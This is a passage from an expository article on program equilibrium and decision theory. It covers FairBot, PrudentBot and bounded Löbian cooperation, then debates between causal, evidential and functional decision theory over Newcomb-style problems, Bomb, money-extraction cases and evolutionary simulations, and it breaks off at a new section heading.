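FairBot 1 cooperates only if it can prove that FairBot 2 cooperates, which depends on whether FairBot 2 can prove that FairBot 1 cooperates, and so on. A finite proof of cooperation can still exist because a proof doesn't have to retrace the programs' steps, whereas two programs that simulate each other follow this chain forever. Line 1 describes what each program would do *if* its search succeeded, and PA can prove this from the code without running the search.

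The proof of Löb's theorem gets rid of the rest of the chain with a single sentence that refers to itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate", so that line 4 is □P → P. Logicians know how to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "□Ψ → P", or in words, "if PA proves this sentence, both FairBots cooperate". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. It then proves "□Ψ → P", which is equivalent to Ψ. It also proves □Ψ, because it can confirm that a given proof is valid. Together these give a proof of P, so □Ψ → □P.
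2. Because □P → P, it follows that □Ψ → P.
3. But "□Ψ → P" is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has just proved Ψ.
4. PA can confirm that proof, so it proves □Ψ, and by step 2 it proves P.

Nothing in this argument assumes that the programs cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that two FairBots defect, because a proof that both will defect wouldn't make either one defect. A FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and here there is such a proof.

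*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes a shorter route that uses a lemma by James Payor and needs no self-referential sentence. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that its members would cooperate if their cooperation were provable. The members cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy, so □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

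If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is trivially true. A proof of *x* therefore gives a proof that the group is trustworthy, which leads the members to cooperate. This establishes □*x* → *x*, so the group is trustworthy. The members can prove this by the same argument, so they cooperate. According to the original post, this method is roughly three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, judged by the length and complexity of the proofs.

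### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Filan similarly objects that Oesterheld's program would cooperate with a rock. Barasz and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but didn't, so with suitable payoffs it has "cooperated" in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody thinks she should repay the virus by spreading it. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

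Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot, like FairBot, unexploitable. The second makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

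The second condition needs the extra axiom because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 takes it as an axiom. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot meets the condition. As in the FairBot proof, each program then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so the two cooperate by Löb's theorem.

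The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If it used PA for both conditions, it would defect against its copy, because PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. It would still be unexploitable, because that depends only on the first condition.

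The table gives the payoffs for all pairings of the four programs, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

No program does better than PrudentBot in any column. An owner who follows CDT and expects one of these four opponents can therefore submit PrudentBot, whatever probabilities she assigns to them.

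Barasz and colleagues prove that a program like PrudentBot needs a test involving a third program to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a program chooses its move based only on what PA proves about the opponent's move against it, and suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program now has the same information about FairBot as it has about CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both. To distinguish them, it must use information about how they play against another program.

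Like any other program, PrudentBot does badly against some opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe one called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of programs like FairBot that rely on more and more assumptions of consistency. Any program in their framework that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with programs far enough along the series.

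"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" describes TrollBot as unlikely to arise naturally and PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents one might expect. It doesn't claim that rational agents in general will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, since real agents rarely exchange source code reliably and the proofs might take far too long to find.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot as defined can't run on a real computer because, if no proof exists, it keeps searching and never makes a move. A practical version must limit the length of the proofs it considers, but then the proof of cooperation might be too long for it to find.

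Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit; the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper in 2019. The theorem's simplest form concerns a statement *p*[*k*] about programs that search for proofs of up to *k* characters. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every *k* above some number, if *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*[*k*] is true. Then, for every *k* above some possibly larger number, *p*[*k*] has such a proof.

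The proof fits within the limit because most of it is the same for every *k*. It gets longer mainly because it includes the number *k* written out, and a trillion takes only 13 digits, so the limit grows much faster than the proof. The theorem doesn't give the value of *k* at which the proof starts to fit.

Critch and colleagues apply it to two programs. The first, DUPOC(*k*), is FairBot with a limit, and its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The second, CUPOD(*k*), is its mirror image, "cooperate unless proof of defection":

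DUPOC(*k*): if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent cooperates, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

CUPOD(*k*): if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent defects, defect; otherwise, cooperate.

The limit on proof length can change how these programs play. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about a program. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD easily proves that DefectBot will defect, so it defects too.

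For large *k*, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier program. CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, while DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects. But if CUPOD found a proof that it defects against its copy, it would defect, and the limited version of Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists. By the same reasoning, two DUPOCs find a proof that they cooperate.

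DUPOC cooperates because there is a short proof that it will, and its search finds that proof. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that it would defect, usually because they expected an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Another argument for defection assumes that the question is too difficult for a short proof, in which case the search would fail and the program would take its default action.

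They suggest that institutions should move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones before opening their workings to each other. If an institution cooperates until it is sure the other side won't, greater transparency may make each side sure that the other won't cooperate. The analogy is loose, because institutions don't search for formal proofs.

### The price of a proof

DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within its limit. If an opponent would cooperate but has badly tangled code, DUPOC defects. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand.

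Finding the proof is a bigger practical problem. In the simplest design, a program goes through every possible text in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of length 50. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs check the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

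This helps only if the programmers know in advance roughly which proof they will need. The more they must agree on beforehand, the closer they come to needing one exact program. Critch and colleagues recognise this trade-off between speed and flexibility. They pose as an open problem whether two DUPOCs can run on an ordinary computer and how much their code could differ.

Other programs try to prove conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". With large proof-search limits, it cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Its defensive counterpart, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects".

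Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They consider a natural argument for this, but it relies on a symmetry that isn't exact. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so one should cooperate and the other defect, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because it would then be cooperating with a defector. However, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that both use.

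### The mirror argument made exact

Earlier work had assumed only that the proof system extended Peano arithmetic (PA) and met certain efficiency conditions. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make the argument work by choosing a suitable system. They add two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it.

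Swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's, including the statement it tries to prove. When the two programs play each other, their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and they make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the limit on proof length.

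DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the limit, so both searches fail and each program makes its default move.

The result is exact for this proof system. In a system where "cooperate" took fewer symbols than "defect", swapping them would change a proof's length, and one search might succeed at a limit where the other failed.

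Duclaux and colleagues also show that, for large enough limits, DIMCID defects against every program. This corrects Critch and colleagues, who had given DIMCID's cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example. If there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would follow, because its first half would be false. DIMCID would then find a proof of that statement and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects whatever the opponent does. This also settles another of the open problems, what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID. DUPOC can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect.

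Mistakes like this are easy to make by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in total. Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs and proof system, so a reader still has to examine ten definitions before trusting the results.

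More than half of the code supports one step that earlier work had assumed. The limited version of Löb's theorem requires the proof system to confirm each of its own proofs with a second proof of reasonable length. Critch and colleagues assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough.

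### PrudentBot with a limit

Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs. In the other nine, a program needs to prove that another program's search has failed, and nobody knows whether it can do so within its own limit.

Proving that a search has failed can be hard. Consider a program that searches for a proof of up to *k* symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would have established something false, so the program defects. If a proof of at most *k* symbols showed that the search fails and the program therefore defects, the search would have found it. Any such proof must be longer than *k* symbols.

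This problem affects PrudentBot directly. The unlimited version uses the assumption that PA is consistent to show that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. The limited version similarly needs a proof that no contradiction can be proved in fewer than about *k* symbols. Such a proof exists for every *k*, because there are only finitely many short proofs to check. Its length must exceed some fixed power of *k*, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether it can be as short as about *k*.

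Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited searches with the right settings. Critch and colleagues were less sure and left open whether a limited PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one that uses the same limit for both conditions and still takes advantage of CooperateBot. When it plays DUPOC or its own copy, both programs cooperate and get 2 each if it can prove within its limit that a search fails. Otherwise it defects, and each program gets 1.

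## Whether losing money shows that a decision theory is wrong

A table of payoffs supports PrudentBot, because none of the other three programs beats it in any column. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) want to rank decision theories the same way, by what their followers earn. Causal decision theorists mostly agree about who earns what in the disputed cases, but they deny that the earnings show which choice is rational.

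### The argument from riches

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Written out as an argument, the question becomes:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can expect to end up much richer than two-boxers.
2. Both groups want only money, and both face the same problem with the same information.
3. If followers of one theory can expect to do better than followers of another in the same problem, the second theory is not the correct account of rational choice.
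4. CDT tells its followers to take both boxes.
5. Therefore CDT is not the correct account of rational choice.

David Lewis answered in 1981 that the riches were reserved for the irrational. A two-boxer usually finds the opaque box empty, so she had no million dollars to take. She took all the money that was there, while the one-boxer left a thousand dollars behind. On this view, the two groups do not face the same problem in the sense premise 3 needs, because the predictor filled their boxes differently.

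James Joyce, who also defends CDT, has a version that makes the causal side more vivid. On Friday, a psychologist paid a million dollars into the agent's bank account if he expected her to refuse a thousand-dollar bill he would later offer her, and nothing if he expected her to accept it. On Monday, he stops her on her way to the bank and offers her the bill. Her account balance will be the same whether or not she takes it.

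Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that causal theorists should not say the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays for a predicted act and would pay just as much if that act turned out to be rational, so Newcomb's problem is very different from a case in which someone pays people for being irrational. Greene argues that if rationality depends on what an act causes, causal theorists should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

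Evidential decision theorists can't rely on the argument from losing money either. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, EDT also recommends taking both, and its followers usually find the million missing. Anyone who one-boxes in that version can make the same argument against EDT.

### Greene's experiments

Greene wants to judge decision theories as a pharmacist judges drugs, by testing what they do. He takes the idea from Schelling, who asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and promised a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Game theory gave no reason to prefer either side, and pairs who choose at random win half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads", so pairs win much more often than that. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best here is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

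The tests are thought experiments. Greene imagines a world in which everything the agent believes about her situation is accurate, and works out the average result of each option. The result depends on what the experimenter varies and what he holds fixed.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act does not cause | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
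| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | One box | Two boxes | Abstain |
| The decision theory | Whatever the theory does not cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

The first row gives CDT's answers and the second gives EDT's, though an EDT agent smokes if the tickle defence succeeds. The third row gives Greene's own answers. An agent's decision theory affects what an accurate predictor expects of her, so adopting a theory that recommends taking one box causes the box to be full. Her theory has no effect on whether she has a lesion. Greene can therefore recommend taking one box while using only ordinary causation.

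Greene's reason for testing theories is that it seems odd to count rationality as a handicap. If several people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we would expect the most rational of them to do best. A causal theorist doesn't have to share this expectation. She can say that Greene has answered a question about which theory it is best to have, but she was asking which box to take.

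Greene's test is also less favourable to FDT than it first appears. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, no decision theory she adopts can affect it. An FDT agent would still take one box in such a case, but Greene says that an experiment on it would test whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides.

The timing of the prediction is also a problem for Meacham's cohesive theory, in which the agent follows the strategy she would have chosen with no evidence. If she scores strategies causally, one-boxing helps only if the prediction has not yet been made, and without evidence she has to guess whether it has. With the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if she thinks there is less than a 0.1% chance that the prediction has not yet been made. Greene finds none of the earlier theories he tests entirely satisfactory, and he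 suspects that no theory comes out best in every suitable experiment.

### A purchase that loses money on average

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem ends up with less than a one-boxer, but she still leaves with $1,000 more than she brought. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent pays to take part and loses money on average, although she could have declined.

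A seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the money, and he loses 0.25 dollars on average (1 − 0.25 × 3). An EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

A CDT agent holds yesterday's prediction fixed. Let *p*₀ be the probability he gives to her having predicted that he would buy nothing, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the probabilities for the first and second box. The chances of finding money are:

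First box: *p*₀ + *p*₂

Second box: *p*₀ + *p*₁

The two boxes' chances of containing money add up to 1 + *p*₀, because the three probabilities add up to 1. At least one box must therefore have a 50% or higher chance of containing money, and CDT calculates the expected gain from buying it as at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The buyer therefore buys it. After paying, he takes his own choice into account, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and wishes he had kept the dollar.

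In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 0.20 dollars. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and he expects that to lose him 0.25 dollars, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

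Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't commit himself on Monday, but this doesn't excuse CDT, because being able to commit then wouldn't save him. The seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, so CDT would value a commitment to buy one of them at 0.50 dollars or more, just as it values the purchase on Tuesday. To avoid the loss, he would have to bind himself before Sunday. An EDT agent who knew that he would switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase.

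### How causal theorists can reply

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than a random guess, which would be right half the time because he always buys one of the two boxes. This weakens an objection a causal theorist might make, that no one could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put 2.10 dollars in the box she expects him to leave. Under CDT, buying one of the boxes then has an expected value of at least 0.05 dollars, but he loses about 0.055 dollars on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Someone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

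If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, she would be right half the time, and he would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT doesn't require him to use the coin. At best he is indifferent between tossing it and buying the box he thinks more valuable, and an extra cent in one box can end that indifference. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him toss the coin. Tossing it would then lose him money, so a CDT agent would buy a box without tossing it, as before.

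Some causal theorists accept a revised theory, ratificationism, that requires the buyer to randomise when neither box looks acceptable once he has decided on it. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. This might keep him from buying, since he no longer knows that at least one box holds money, so Oesterheld and Conitzer need more complicated schemes to make every such buyer lose money.

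A causal theorist can defend the purchase instead of revising the theory. At least one box always holds 3 dollars, so anyone who walks away has missed a purchase that would have made a profit of 2 dollars. This is Lewis's reply again, but it is weaker here because the two-boxer knew which extra thousand she was taking, while the buyer can't tell which box is full, and whichever one he chooses is probably empty.

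A causal theorist could also say that such sellers don't exist, as some say of Newcomb's predictor. But nobody profits from setting up Newcomb's problem, whereas the seller earns 0.25 dollars from each CDT buyer. If many people followed CDT and others could predict their choices, someone would have a reason to offer this sale.

### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Schmied's story of the glitter and the bomb is based on it. In MacAskill's version, an agent chooses between two boxes. Left is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it. Taking Right, the safe box, costs 100 dollars, whereas in Schmied's story it means cleaning up glitter. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ times simulated the agent and left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the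 universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose 100 dollars. An FDT agent takes Left and burns, because a simulation that returned "Left" would almost certainly have kept the bomb out of the box. She would take Right only if burning were more than 10²⁴ times as bad for her as losing the 100 dollars.

MacAskill thinks this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He considers FDT's advice here worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

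Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft, replied that we should judge an agent by how she does across everything that could have happened when the predictor set up the problem. Stating a decision problem properly requires a procedure for putting agents into it. In Bomb, that procedure almost never leads someone who would take Left to a bomb. If it were run 10²⁴ times with such people, about one would burn and the rest would each save 100 dollars. Demski's standard is expected utility according to the agent's prior, which updateless theories also use.

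MacAskill objects that a prior can be out of date. If a woman used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, she should choose hummus. Demski answers that her prior also supports choosing hummus in that case. If she was at first 70% sure that she would prefer avocado, always taking avocado would satisfy her 70% of the time, while taking whichever she turned out to prefer would satisfy her every time. The best policy uses her new evidence unless someone has acted on a prediction of how she would use it.

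The verdict also depends on what the simulation saw, as another commenter on the critique points out. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the prediction depended on what the algorithm returns when there is no bomb. The real agent's response to seeing the bomb then affects nothing else, and an updateless agent takes Right. (The commenter still thinks that some version of Bomb tells against updateless theory as a guide for humans.)

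Guaranteed Payoffs rules out many choices besides burning to death in Bomb. Parfit's hitchhiker, once she is in the city, is also certain of her situation and of what paying will cost, so under the principle she should keep the money. Likewise, an agent who can see the million in Newcomb's transparent box should take the thousand as well. Anyone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay the driver and the other agent should leave the thousand has already rejected the principle. In Bomb, the loss is much larger and the error that leads to it is much rarer, which makes it much harder to be content with having had the better policy.

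### Procreation

Schwarz objects to FDT with a different kind of case. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he highly values being alive, even miserably. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a good chance that the man would not exist. Following FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable.

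Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 60, and never having existed 0. If *q* is the probability that his father followed FDT, then under FDT having children has an expected value of 60 and staying childless has one of 100(1 − *q*), so an FDT agent has children whenever *q* is above 0.4. A CDT agent knows that he already exists, so he stays childless and gets 100.

Unlike Bomb, this objection involves no prediction. The agent gives up 40 because another person chose by the same algorithm, and his own disposition never benefited him. A follower of FDT could answer that Schwarz compares only people who were born. If every man in the family had faced this choice and followed CDT, the first would have had 100 and no son. A CDT agent can enjoy his childless life only because his father chose differently. This explains why a long line of FDT agents exists, but it gives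 the son something closer to a debt than a benefit, and a selfish agent might not care about that.

By Greene's test, the son should stay childless. His father chose before the son was born, so no theory the son adopts could have affected whether he exists.

### Act, disposition and algorithm

Part of the dispute comes from three separate questions: which act is rational now, which disposition is best to have, and which algorithm an engineer should build. The case of a blackmail victim shows why the answers may differ.

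Once the letter has come, she loses 10 if she follows CDT and pays, but 100 if she follows FDT and refuses. The two sides nearly agree about her disposition, since Schwarz and MacAskill can both accept that it is better to have been a person who refuses, if blackmailers rarely misjudge her.

MacAskill uses chess to illustrate how a standard for judging acts may make a poor set of instructions. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between standards and instructions, because they compare FDT with CDT as if both were standards for judging acts, but defend FDT by saying that its followers get more utility.

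MacAskill proposes global CDT, which applies CDT to everything, including acts, rules, characters and dispositions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is then the right act, but a disposition to cooperate may be the right one to have. Yudkowsky would call this reflectively inconsistent, but MacAskill sees no contradiction, because a good disposition can lead to a bad act. Global CDT has the same gap as rewriting, because it gives an agent no reason to acquire a disposition for the sake of predictions already made.

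An engineer has to answer a broader question, because an algorithm must handle every situation the agent will meet, within the agent's limits on time and memory. MacAskill thinks the best algorithm would look like none of the standard theories. He says he follows none of them himself, since calculating expected utilities over all possible acts would take him years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill answers that what he would want for her depends on the world she lives in, and that he would hope she followed something else if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

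Schwarz suggests that the engineer could change what the agent wants instead of her decision theory. If a victim hates giving in to blackmail so much that it feels like a loss of more than 90 on top of the payment, she should refuse under CDT. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares about the other player's payoff as much as her own, she gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people preferences like these, and that a CDT agent who cares about others would do well in a world like ours. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says this situation practically never arises.

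Unlike an FDT agent, the caring player cooperates even with a program that always defects. She does so because she values the 3 units the program gets as much as she would value her own, though she gets 0. This is a good outcome by her new preferences, but a bad one for an engineer who wanted her to win units for herself.

### Which problems count

The argument from riches needs a limit on which problems count, because without one every theory would fail. A demon could kill everyone who follows CDT, or pay them a million dollars each. Schwarz imagines an environment in which somebody offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones.

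Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory gets the best results only in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. MacAskill considers their argument weak because nobody can define the class of problems it covers.

Greene states the fairness condition more carefully. He calls a problem theory-extensional if its rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the theory the agent follows. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional because the predictor responds only to the predicted act. The problem with the demon who kills CDT agents is not, and Greene says we learn no more about CDT from this demon than we would learn about a flu drug from a poisoner who kills only the patients who took it. Bomb is theory-extensional too, since its predictor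 also responds to a predicted act, so defenders of FDT can't dismiss it as unfair.

Even this restriction doesn't guarantee that there is a best theory. For any theory T, one can use a diagonal argument to construct a problem in which T's followers must do badly. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and pressing the one that T is less likely to recommend in this very problem pays 100 dollars. If T recommends the two equally often, the left one pays. A follower of T gets at most 50 dollars on average, because she presses the winning button no more than half the time. A simple machine that always presses that button gets 100. The problem looks fair because everybody gets the same pay for the same press, whatever theory they follow, but its rule mentions T, and a different theory would require a different rule.

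Oesterheld and Conitzer accept a simpler version of the point, that any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards the rival's followers. They therefore look for cases where an agent voluntarily loses money. A demon who favours one theory can leave followers of all the others poorer by comparison, but he has no general way to make them hand over money when they could refuse and keep what they had.

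This test is stricter than the argument from riches, but its result still depends on when one starts counting gains and losses. In counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent hands over 100 dollars after she has seen the coin land tails, when she could have walked away. Her defenders start counting before the toss, when her policy gains 4,950 dollars on average. The CDT buyer has no such defence, because his disposition to buy loses 0.25 dollars on average even when counted from before the seller makes her prediction. He expects a profit at the moment of choosing, but agrees that he has lost once he has bought the box.

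Fairness matters less to an engineer. If she expects real opponents to punish agents that use a particular theory, even unfairly, she should build an agent that uses a different theory or one whose theory her opponents can't recognise.

### Letting the theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by simulation. In the first game, 10,000 agents meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third follow FDT, and a third always defect, as Topper takes CDT to require. Each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise.

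In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After each generation of 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring those who earned most, and removes 1%, mainly those who earned least. It also changes 0.1% to a random type. FDT agents eventually take over. When the signal is right only 60% of the time, cooperating offers FDT agents no gain, so they always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents. They begin to win when the signal is right about 65% of the time.

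FDT agents also need enough other FDT agents around them to benefit from cooperating. When CDT agents outnumber them nine to one and Topper turns off the random changes, the ratio stays about the same. With random changes, more FDT agents keep appearing until there are enough for cooperation to benefit them.

The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. By Topper's formulas, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, and FDT agents take over within 100 generations. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate relative to the sizes of the prizes, FDT agents also take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents.

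In the third game, each agent picks a number between 0 and 100, trying to match two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another's guesses when estimating the average, and admits that this makes them rather shallow. Once no random guessers are left, both types guess 0 and tie.

A causal theorist could have predicted the first two results without running the program. It copies agents according to their earnings over many rounds, which depend partly on how others predict them, so it measures which disposition earns the most, not whether an agent who can see both prizes should take them. The choice of games also matters, because none of them includes a case like Bomb or a father who followed the same theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the signal shows the agent's type rather than her act, which brings the game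 close to the kind that Greene excludes. An agent who made all the same moves as an FDT agent for other reasons would send a different signal, and FDT agents would defect against her.

### A policy-maker's measure

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists keep saying one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He suggests taking the view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education. He then counts as best the theory *d* with the highest E(U(*d*)), the average utility people would have if everyone followed *d*.

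By this measure, he finds a theory that does better than both CDT and EDT in ordinary cases. In his models, CDT and EDT rank acts by their average results across a population. Under his *personal decision theory*, each agent instead asks what each act would do for her. Suppose 60% of people would be happier smoking and 40% would be happier abstaining, and each person scores 1 for the choice that suits her and 0 for the other. If everyone follows CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

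Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is the best possible theory by this measure if two assumptions hold. Agents' beliefs must be correct where their theory relies on them, and a theory must affect people's utility only through the acts it leads to. The first assumption is very demanding, because a personal decision theorist has to know exactly how each act would turn out for her. Many causal theorists would also say that CDT already tells an agent to use whatever she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some of them read CDT this way, but he has found no clear statement of that reading.

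Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because a theory can also affect people's utility through the prediction. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. With the usual prizes, the difference in average winnings is:

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = 1,000 − 1,000,000Δ

CDT's followers earn more on average than EDT's if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor reads each person's way of deciding and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and EDT's followers earn $979,000 more. If she goes only by birthplace and height, as Neal's predictor might, teaching people a new theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT's followers earn $1,000 more. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, so its followers earn the same as CDT's, assuming the predictor predicts their choices equally well. Under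 the same assumption, followers of any theory that has everyone take one box earn the same as EDT's. FDT is such a theory when the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

Sjölander's formula can therefore favour either side, depending on how much a change of theory would change the prediction (Δ). That depends partly on when the change comes. A policy-maker who reforms the schools years before the predictor arrives can make Δ large. A woman already standing in front of the boxes can still change her mind about decision theory, but the predictor has already made its prediction, so Δ is zero and the formula favours taking both boxes.

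## Whether counterfactuals about one's own algorithm can be defined

A policy-maker could at least estimate Sjölander's Δ by teaching CDT to one group and EDT to another and comparing what the predictor expects of each. An FDT agent has to work out what the predictor would have done if her algorithm, which returns one output for each input, had returned a different one, and no such trial can tell her that. Statements of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, and the FDT formula assumes that she already has a graph that supplies them.

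### Supposing the impossible

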